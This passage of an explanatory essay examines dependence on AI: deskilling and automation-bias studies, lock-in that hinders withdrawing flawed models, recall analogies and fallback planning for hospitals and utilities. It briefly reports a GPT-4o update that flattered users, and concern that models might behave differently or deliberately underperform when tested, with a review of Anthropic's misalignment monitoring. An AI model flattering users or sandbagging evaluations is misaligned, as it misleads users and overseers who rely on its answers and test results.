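The detection rate on days with AI is also puzzling. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days. In a randomised trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth, so doctors who had kept their skills and saw similar patients should have reached about 34% (28.4% × 1.2). Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less careful even with the AI's help. The second explanation is plausible, since an earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less when AI was looking for polyps. But we can't tell from the study which is right, and Budzyń and two co-authors later described the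 study as hypothesis-generating.

### No lasting loss in Norway or Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

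| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After the AI was gone, neither group was measurably better or worse than at the start, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

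The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI from day to day, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after a while without AI. If so, doctors would perform worst in the first days of an outage, when a hospital has had the least time to find extra help.

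Okumura, Kudo and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the hospital introduced AI got better even in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

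Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team attributes the difference to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients. The team also thinks AI would have made little difference to finding the cancers, because they averaged about two centimetres across.

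### Learning with the answers at hand

Unlike experienced doctors, schoolchildren may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, which covered roughly 15% of the term's material.

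The pupils practised in three groups and then took an exam without help. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains.

| Group | Practice, compared with textbooks only | Exam without AI, compared with textbooks only |
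|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch" and learned less as a result. GPT Tutor's hints seem to have prevented this harm, but the pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those with textbooks, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. A teacher who judged them by their practice work would have greatly overestimated what they had learned.

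The 17% fall is a relative figure, equal to about five marks out of 100. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, questions whether the fall was real. Classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results, so 1,000 pupils in fifty classes provide less information than 1,000 unrelated pupils. When the reanalysis used a statistical method designed for a small number of groups, the evidence no longer supported a fall. Pupils also took the exam only minutes after practice, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

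### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

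| Experiment | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues' first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

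How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without the AI. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, even though their scores on the first test were similar.

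The AI group probably missed the practice that the others were getting, or lost patience with working things out, since adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Participants got the same pay whether or not their answers were right, so they had less reason to persist than a nurse or a grid operator would. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

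### What longer studies find

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. They estimated that pupils who adopted AI got higher homework marks but did worse in closed-book exams, and later in entrance exams. We would expect this pattern if AI were doing the homework. But the pupils weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a non-experimental analysis of millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, also found that pupils studied and learned less after ChatGPT appeared.

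Several randomised experiments from 2026 found no harm, or a benefit:

- **One week later.** In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI while learning still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher a week later. That would move an average student to about the 58th percentile.
- **Science revision.** In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils who revised with an AI tutor scored about 14.0 marks, compared with 11.4 for those who revised as usual. About 31% of the pupils didn't take the final test, and more of them were from the usual-revision group, which could have biased the result.
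- **Just after losing AI.** *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm to people's performance immediately after they lost access. Those with less education did slightly better than similar people who had never had it.

These results may be consistent with the others, because AI can either explain something a student would otherwise have misunderstood or do the exercise the student would have learned from. The results for GPT Tutor and for people who asked for hints fit this explanation, but no single experiment has tested it across all these settings. A week is also short compared with the years it takes to train a doctor.

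Oettl and colleagues consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. A doctor who is out of practice may recover quickly, as the Norwegian results suggest, but one who never learned the skill would have to learn it from the beginning. This is still a concern about the future, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after using AI.

### Accepting the AI's mistakes

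The experiments on automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

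The AI was fictitious, and it was wrong far more often than a real product would be. The experiment also didn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms with no suggestion. Another study made that comparison for cancers that an AI had failed to mark. Ten British breast-screening readers typically found 71% of those cancers on their own, but only 39% when using the AI. Apparently they took a missing mark to mean that nothing was wrong.

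Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. Researchers had inserted serious errors into some of the advice given to half of the doctors, and that half reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

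Of the three effects, automation bias has the best evidence. It comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the advice people received, and all of them found harm when the advice was wrong or incomplete. The experiments were small and artificial, so Sánchez treats them only as a signal, and they don't show how often such errors happen in real hospitals. Some of the evidence that people fail to learn also comes from randomised studies, but the results conflict and seem to depend on how people use the AI. The evidence for deskilling is the weakest, because it comes mainly from the Polish study, and the Norwegian and Japanese studies didn't confirm it.

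Automation bias is a safety problem even if the AI never goes offline, because it can undermine human checking. Experience offers some protection. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. But they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong, so a hospital can't rely on experienced staff to catch every error.

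### When is it safe to lose a skill?

Losing some skills does little harm. Most adults have let their mental arithmetic get rusty, and few are worse off for it. Oettl and colleagues call this the "calculator precedent" and argue that calculators freed mathematicians for harder problems. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that a doctor who trusts AI to spot growths during a colonoscopy may pay more attention to hidden parts of the bowel or to deciding which growths matter. They think this reliance becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong.

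In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, an expert sums up one side of the debate as "who cares if more cancer is identified". According to the expert, the other side may reply that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

In the later period of the Polish study, doctors found more adenomas with AI than without it (25.3% against 22.4%), but both rates were below the original 28.4%. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that the doctors gave up some skill in return for better detection. If AI caused the fall, they had come to depend on it without any overall gain in detection. The study provides no evidence that they lost any skill if the fall was caused by a change in patients.

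A simple calculation shows when the exchange would be worthwhile. Suppose people succeed at a task at rate *A* with the tool, and succeeded at rate *B* before they had it. Once their skill has faded, they succeed at rate *C* without it. If the tool is unavailable for a share *f* of the work, their average success rate is:

*(1 − f)A + fC*

This is higher than *B* as long as:

*f < (A − B) / (A − C)*

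Suppose AI raises a clinic's adenoma detection rate from 30% to 36%, but its doctors now reach only 24% without it. The clinic's average rate is still higher than before as long as the AI is available more than half the time. If the AI is unavailable 1% of the time, the average is 35.9%, so the lost skill makes almost no difference to the average.

But this calculation treats every failure as equally harmful and assumes that people notice when the tool fails. So the risk of losing a skill depends on how often the tool fails, how serious a failure is and whether anyone else can step in. The entries below are estimates.

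| Skill | How the tool fails | Worst likely harm | Who can step in | Safe to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a bill | Almost never | A small overpayment | Anyone with a phone | Yes |
| Remembering drug interactions | Outages of a few hours; occasional wrong answers | Injury or death | A pharmacist, or a reference work | Partly; doctors must still recognise a suspicious answer |
| Finding adenomas | Rare breakdowns; some missed growths | A cancer that doctors could have prevented | A colleague, or the same doctor on another day | Not while doctors are supposed to catch what the AI misses |
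| Running a grid without forecasting software | Rarely | A blackout | A few trained operators | No |

A tool that rarely fails isn't necessarily safer to depend on. People need their own skills less often but also practice them less, so they may be at their worst when the tool does fail. Budzyń and two co-authors point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. When the automation fails, a pilot has to land the plane with whatever skill remains, whereas a doctor can usually postpone a colonoscopy by a week.

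Age also matters. Adults who stop doing sums in their heads have already used arithmetic to learn other things. Liu and colleagues argue that children still need to master fractions, even though a calculator can handle them, because they can't learn algebra otherwise.

Other people can step in only if they have kept the skill. If every hospital in a region uses the same AI, doctors at the next hospital may be just as out of practice. The Madrid doctor who was calm about losing OpenEvidence pointed out that his generation had learned medicine without AI. Younger colleagues can turn to those doctors for help now, but those doctors will eventually retire.

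## Does dependence make a flawed AI system harder to correct or withdraw?

A hospital whose staff can no longer work without an AI system will find it hard to give the system up, even after a dangerous fault is discovered. This is lock-in, where users stay with a system because changing it or giving it up is too difficult or expensive. The argument that lock-in threatens safety starts with plans for handling a dangerous model, which assume that somebody can restrict it or switch it off. If many people depend on the model, switching it off harms them, so whoever has to decide will wait longer or never act.

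Dependence could plausibly make a flawed AI system harder to correct or withdraw, but there is still little evidence of this from AI. Companies have delayed new models several times in 2026, and user protest has postponed the retirement of an old one. There is no well-documented case of a dangerous model staying in service because a hospital or a power company couldn't do without it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

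David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a new technology is easy to change while nobody can foresee its harms, but that by the time the harms are clear, the rest of the economy has adapted to it and change has become slow and expensive. He noted that an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

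One of Collingridge's examples was lead in petrol. Refiners added lead to make engines run smoothly, and carmakers then designed more powerful engines that needed it. Removing the lead meant changing refineries and engines together. Countries did remove it, but dependence on lead delayed the change by decades. The United States took from the 1970s to 1996 to remove it from fuel for ordinary cars. Collingridge concluded that governments should prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, and keep alternatives available.

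Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to harm. By Collingridge's argument, waiting also makes the model harder to correct or withdraw, because more hospitals will have organised their work around it by the time the data arrive.

AI is easier to correct than petrol in one respect, because a provider can change a model on its own servers overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began restoring the previous version three days later. The reversal was easy partly because OpenAI still had the old version and nobody had built anything that depended on the new one.

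### Can anyone switch it off?

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a shutdown requires people to identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating a greater hazard. A provider can easily reach a model on its own servers, but not an open-weight model that a hospital has downloaded.

Switching off a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has put wrong drug doses into patients' records, the doses stay there until someone corrects them, and other software may have acted on them in the meantime.

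A company may be able to stop without having promised to do so. In an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for dropping commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may help when keeping the old commitments would have been a mistake, but it also leaves more room for commercial pressure.

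### The retirement of GPT-4o

Complaints from users brought GPT-4o back in August 2025. Some users said they had lost a friend, and others said their work had suffered. Sam Altman acknowledged that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

Just before the final removal in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. Thousands signed a petition to keep the model, but OpenAI removed it.

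By then, families had filed lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. OpenAI cited low use and improvements in newer models as reasons for the retirement, which it didn't present as a safety recall.

The protest therefore kept the model available for about six more months. That supports the claim that dependent users can delay a withdrawal, but the delay ended once most people had moved to a successor. The protesters were individuals with little bargaining power. A health ministry that had paid for a national service could probably resist for longer, and might have better reasons to do so.

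### Why delaying a new model is easier

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

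Anthropic's customers did not lose anything they already had. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Claude Opus 5.5 had come out in September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so that quarter's products arrived on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

The clinic in the earlier example writes 30 letters a day with AI and would manage only 12 if it lost the AI. If the next model would let it write 33, delaying that model would deprive the clinic of three extra letters a day, while withdrawing the current one would reduce its output by 18. The clinic would notice the drop of 18 at once, but it might never know about the three it could have gained.

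Companies have held back other new models too:

- **Mythos.** Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that this probably cost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".
- **Astra.** OpenAI paused parts of this model's development in August after tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).
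- **GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI halted its rollout in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports.

These decisions were expensive for the companies, but none took away a tool that hospitals or schools had already built into their work. They suggest that caution is least disruptive before release. But a delay can do harm if the new model would have corrected a dangerous fault in the old one, because customers keep using the faulty one for longer.

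Critics doubt that Anthropic's six-week delay will achieve much. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't check it, because only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when the work is good enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

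### What drug and device recalls suggest

Regulators already have to decide whether to withdraw products that patients depend on. In early 2008, some American patients had severe allergic reactions to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner used in surgery and kidney dialysis. Baxter, which made about half of the country's supply, recalled suspect batches in January and stopped making its multi-dose vials in February. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let hospitals use vials they already had, with precautions, because an immediate recall could have caused a dangerous shortage. Baxter recalled nearly all its remaining heparin at the end of February, once the FDA was satisfied that another manufacturer could meet demand.

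As the argument implies, dependence delayed this recall until a substitute became available. But the delay wasn't necessarily a mistake, since patients can also die without heparin.

In 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and users could inhale the particles. It told people with sleep apnoea, whose breathing repeatedly stops at night, to stop using the machines and consult a doctor. But it told people on life-sustaining ventilators with the same defect not to stop until they had consulted a doctor, because stopping could kill them.

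Officials might leave a flawed AI system in service for two reasons. Withdrawing it might do more harm than the flaw, or it might do less harm overall but be worse for the officials themselves. A regulator who closes a service will get the blame for every cancelled appointment, while the injuries from a faulty model may be scattered across many hospitals and look like doctors' mistakes. Lawsuits, however, encourage providers to fix or withdraw a flawed system, because a provider that leaves a known fault in place may have to pay for the injuries it causes.

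### A flaw in a hospital model

Imagine that 300 hospitals use one model to write discharge letters, answer clinical questions and suggest drug doses. A regulator discovers that the model sometimes fails to adjust its suggested doses for kidney disease, so some patients get dangerously large amounts. The provider is working on a repair but can't say how long it will take. The regulator has the legal power to choose among four responses.

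| Response | Who bears the main risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model immediately | Patients who wait longer, and staff who must work by hand | Tired or unpractised staff make mistakes of their own |
| Allow letters but not dose suggestions | Patients affected by the flaw in uses that are still allowed | Doctors ask for doses anyway, or a letter repeats a wrong one |
| Return to an older version | Patients exposed to the older version's faults | The provider has deleted it, or hospitals' software no longer works with it |
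| Keep using the model under monitoring | Patients with kidney disease, who may not know about the flaw | Doctors and pharmacists miss wrong doses, then get the blame |

Monitoring is the easiest response to announce, but it may be less effective than people expect. The mammogram experiment showed that even experienced doctors often accept an AI's mistakes. Telling doctors exactly which error to look for should help, and a simple program that checks every dose against the patient's kidney tests would help more.

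The choice between suspending the model and keeping it depends heavily on time. Say the flaw seriously harms one patient every two days, or 0.5 a day. If the regulator suspends the model, the disruption harms 1.5 patients a day for the first ten days and 0.2 a day after that, as staff adjust. These numbers are invented. Over *T* days, where *T* is more than ten, the number of patients harmed is:

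*Keeping the model: 0.5T*

*Suspending it: (1.5 × 10) + 0.2(T − 10) = 13 + 0.2T*

Keeping the flawed model and suspending it do equal harm if the repair takes about 43 days. Keeping it does less harm if the provider can repair it sooner, while suspension does less harm if the repair takes three months, even though suspension looks much worse in the first week. A regulator who looked only at the first week would keep the model, and could make the same decision again every week.

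If the hospitals had practised working without the model, so that the disruption harmed only 0.5 patients a day at first, suspending the model would be no worse than keeping it during the first ten days, and better after that.

In this case, the regulator should probably ban dose suggestions immediately but let the model keep writing letters, with a pharmacist checking any doses in them. That would remove most of the danger while keeping most of the benefit. It works only because the flaw affects one identifiable task. If the model were failing to use parts of patients' records across all its tasks, the letters wouldn't be safe either.

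### How good would the evidence be?

The calculation assumed that the regulator knew how many patients the flaw harmed. If the true figure were 5 a day instead of 0.5, suspension would be better from the first day. If it were 0.05, suspension would never be worth it. The evidence about an AI system can easily be too weak to rule out either figure.

One example is the safety evidence in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which considers, among other dangers, whether the company's models might have harmful aims that nobody has noticed, and argues that the expected harm is low. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of this argument in October, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

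The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

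Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review published in November, drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

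Tests can also mislead because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned a model could behave differently in a test, or deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. A regulator testing a repaired model would have to allow for this.

METR was assessing the risk of catastrophe, which is harder to measure than wrong drug doses. Hospitals can count wrong doses by comparing their records with the doses patients should have received, so a regulator could have decent evidence of an ordinary fault like this within weeks. A hidden fault that appears only in unusual conditions may produce nothing to count until it has done serious harm.

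Evidence that an AI model is safe because its abilities are limited has to be gathered again for each more capable model. If hospitals become more dependent on AI in the meantime, the evidence for safety could weaken just as the systems become harder to withdraw.

### Gradual disempowerment

In the hospital example, the regulator can still decide to suspend the model. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about a future in which people lose that kind of control altogether. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI took over most of this work, institutions would have less reason to respond to people.

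This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each company or government replaces people because AI is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors. The losses then reinforce one another. For example, people with less economic power have less influence over the laws that might protect them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses could be permanent.

In a public reply to the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was sceptical that this would happen if developers could make each AI system do what they intended at little extra cost. People could then presumably ask their AI systems to look after their interests and warn them when they were losing influence. He was more worried that a small group might use AI to seize power. However, obedient AI doesn't remove competition, so everyone might see the problem and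 still be unable to stop alone. Countries and companies do sometimes agree on limits, though, and good advice from AI could make agreement easier.

Sienicki and Sienicki take the possibility of permanent loss seriously but argue that delegation doesn't prove it. People who delegate work may keep the right to take it back, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Showing that a loss is permanent requires evidence that all of these have stopped working, and a few years without recovery wouldn't be enough.

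Today's dependence falls far short of that. Doctors, teachers and grid operators can mostly do their work without AI, and regulators are still human. But the hospital example shows how a small part of the process could begin. A regulator might keep full legal authority over a model and still find that every way of using that authority would harm more patients than doing nothing.

### Does infrastructure get better protection?

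The opposing view is that dependence can make a system safer, because societies inspect the things they can't do without, pay for spare capacity and hold operators responsible for failures. A hospital tests its backup generators, for example, but probably doesn't test how its doctors would manage without a chatbot they signed up for themselves. On this view, the most dangerous period is before a tool is officially recognized as essential, when many people rely on it but no institution is responsible for it.

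The events of 2026 partly support this. PJM published a detailed account of July's data-centre disconnections, and regulators were already preparing binding standards. But nobody outside the AI companies could establish whether September's three outages shared a cause. AI companies have begun to accept closer inspection, and Anthropic now works with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. It agreed to this mainly because of what its models might become able to do, rather than because hospitals depend on them.

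Aviation offers evidence for and against this view. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Airlines could cope because they had other aircraft. But regulators acted only after a second crash, more than four months after the first.

Banks are a less encouraging example, because governments inspected the largest ones closely and still rescued several in 2008, thinking a collapse would be worse. Inspection can find a flaw sooner, and liability gives a provider a reason to fix it, but neither gives a hospital another way to work while the model is off.

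## How can a hospital, school, laboratory or utility prepare for losing its AI?

An organisation can prepare by finding out where it uses AI, deciding how long it could manage without each use, choosing a substitute and practising with it. Most of today's uses have a simple substitute, such as typing, so preparation matters most where an organisation has cut the staff who used to do the work, or where the remaining staff are out of practice. Hospitals already plan for losing electronic patient records, and their experience suggests that a written plan helps only if staff know it and have used it.

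*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a similar sequence of steps for British financial firms, which must already decide how much disruption each important service can bear. Shelby applies the method only to invented examples, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works in a real outage.

### Finding every use of AI

A useful list of AI uses describes functions, such as "writing discharge letters", rather than products. Purchase records aren't enough to compile it, because staff often use AI that nobody bought or approved, which Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI". Managers also have to ask staff what they use. If a hospital punishes unapproved use, staff will probably not report much of it.

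AI also arrives inside equipment bought for other reasons. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US agency with agencies from six other countries, covers the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. It warns that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises operators to make suppliers disclose how their products use AI and where the models run. It also advises them to list any component that relies on the AI. For example, a hospital's billing program may contain no AI but still stop when the AI fails, if it takes its codes from AI-written notes.

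The next step is to trace what each function depends on. For a medical app, the hospital needs to know which model the app uses, who provides it, and which cloud company and data centre it runs on. The app's maker may be the only one who knows, so the hospital can ask for a contract that requires the maker to name its provider and pass on any notice that a model will be retired. The hospital should trace its planned substitute too, since Claude and Grok may have failed together in September 2026 because they used the same data centre.

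### How long could each one stop?

The limit for each function should depend on the harm from losing it. CISA gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. A utility could lose that system for several days without much danger, because most warnings would still arrive in time. A demand forecast is more urgent if the operator needs it for tomorrow's schedule.

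Each function needs a limit on wrong output as well as a time limit, because a model can get worse while it keeps answering. When errors exceed that limit, staff stop using the AI, just as they would if it had gone offline. Shelby compares this kind of decline to "grey failure" in computer networks, where a component still runs but doesn't work properly. Software that only checks whether the service responds won't detect it.

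A list for several institutions might include entries like these. The limits are illustrative.

| Function | What it relies on | Longest outage | Stop using it if | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: warning of deterioration | The hospital's own computers and records | An hour | It misses patients whom nurses identify | Simpler scores from pulse, breathing and blood pressure |
| Hospital: writing visit notes | An app, a model provider and a cloud company | A day | Drafts repeatedly contain invented symptoms | Typing |
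| School: coursework with a chatbot | A model provider and the school's accounts | A week, but less near a deadline | It gives pupils wrong explanations | An assignment that doesn't need AI |
| Laboratory: sorting texts for a study | One exact version of a model | A month | Its labels stop matching those of human readers | An open-weight model |
| Utility: forecasting demand | The utility's computers and an outside weather forecast | Until the next schedule is due | Its errors exceed those of the older method | The older statistical method |

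Shelby would give most attention to functions that are critical and have no workable fallback. In one example, a bank replaces its rule-based payment-monitoring program with a machine-learning model, then scraps the rules. Keeping the rules up to date would cost money, but it would give the bank something to return to. Another firm that uses a chatbot to answer customers is in a much better position because its call centre could take over, unless the firm later cuts the centre's staff to save money.

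### Comparing the fallbacks

The main options protect against different failures, so an organisation may need more than one.

| Fallback | Cost | Loss of quality | Doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second provider | Another contract, and testing for both models | Usually small, after testing | A shared cloud or data centre; errors both models make; loss of the user's own internet connection |
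| An open-weight model on local machines | Computers, electricity and people to maintain them | Small for simple tasks, larger for hard ones | Local power or equipment failure; the model's own errors; some attacks |
| An older specialised tool | Maintenance, and sometimes a licence | Varies; it does only one task | Wrong data that both tools use |
| Manual work | Staff time and regular practice | Slower, and often less complete | Staff shortages, lost skills and tired people's mistakes |

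A second provider that bills by use may charge little while idle, but keeping it ready takes continuous work. ThinkTech's *Vendor Concentration* points out that instructions written for one model may need rewriting for another. It recommends sending some everyday work to both providers so that staff find problems before an outage. Software that connects an app to several providers makes switching easier, but if that software fails, the app may be unable to reach any of them.

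A local open-weight model keeps working when the internet connection or the provider fails. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A hospital that was happy with its AI's discharge letters three months ago would hardly notice a three-month lag. But the largest open-weight models need expensive computers, and a hospital that runs a smaller one will be further behind.

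An older tool can be useful even when the AI is working. If a utility runs its old demand forecast alongside the AI's, a large difference between them is a reason to check both. The comparison won't reveal an error in a weather forecast that both used.

Manual work is the fallback that needs the least technology, but it often can't handle the full load. A clinic that writes 30 letters a day with AI and could manage only 12 without it would need two and a half times as many people to keep up. It is unlikely to employ them just in case, so its plan should specify which 12 letters to write first, such as those for patients whose medicines have changed.

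The best fallback can also depend on how long the AI is unavailable. Staff might work by hand for the first hour, then switch to a second provider if the outage continues. If the provider closed permanently, the institution would need a new contract and much more testing.

### How much does a second provider help?

A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year (0.005 × 8,760 hours). If a hospital adds a second provider that is equally reliable and fails independently of the first, both would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year (0.005² × 8,760 hours).

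Real providers can share a cloud company, a data centre or a network, so their failures may coincide more often. Engineers commonly allow for this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain, the model divides each component's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause. The shared fraction is called beta, or *β*. If each provider is down for a fraction *u* of the year, then both are down for approximately:

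*βu + ((1 − β)u)²*

The first term covers outages with a shared cause, and the second covers independent outages that happen to overlap. If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, shared outages last 4.4 hours a year and overlaps add 11 minutes, for a total of about 4.6 hours.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (*β*) | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
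| 5% | 2.4 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 30% | 13.2 hours |

With *β* at 10%, adding a third provider would reduce the total only from 4.6 to 4.4 hours, because the model assumes that a shared cause stops every provider. Keeping two providers and halving *β* to 5% would reduce it to 2.4 hours. A hospital with two providers may therefore gain more by making sure they use different data centres than by paying for a third.

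The basic model assumes that the providers are equally reliable and that each outage is either independent or affects all of them. In reality, a shared fault might stop one provider and only slow another. The calculation also assumes that shared outages last as long as others on average, because Fleming's *β* is a share of failures rather than of outage hours.

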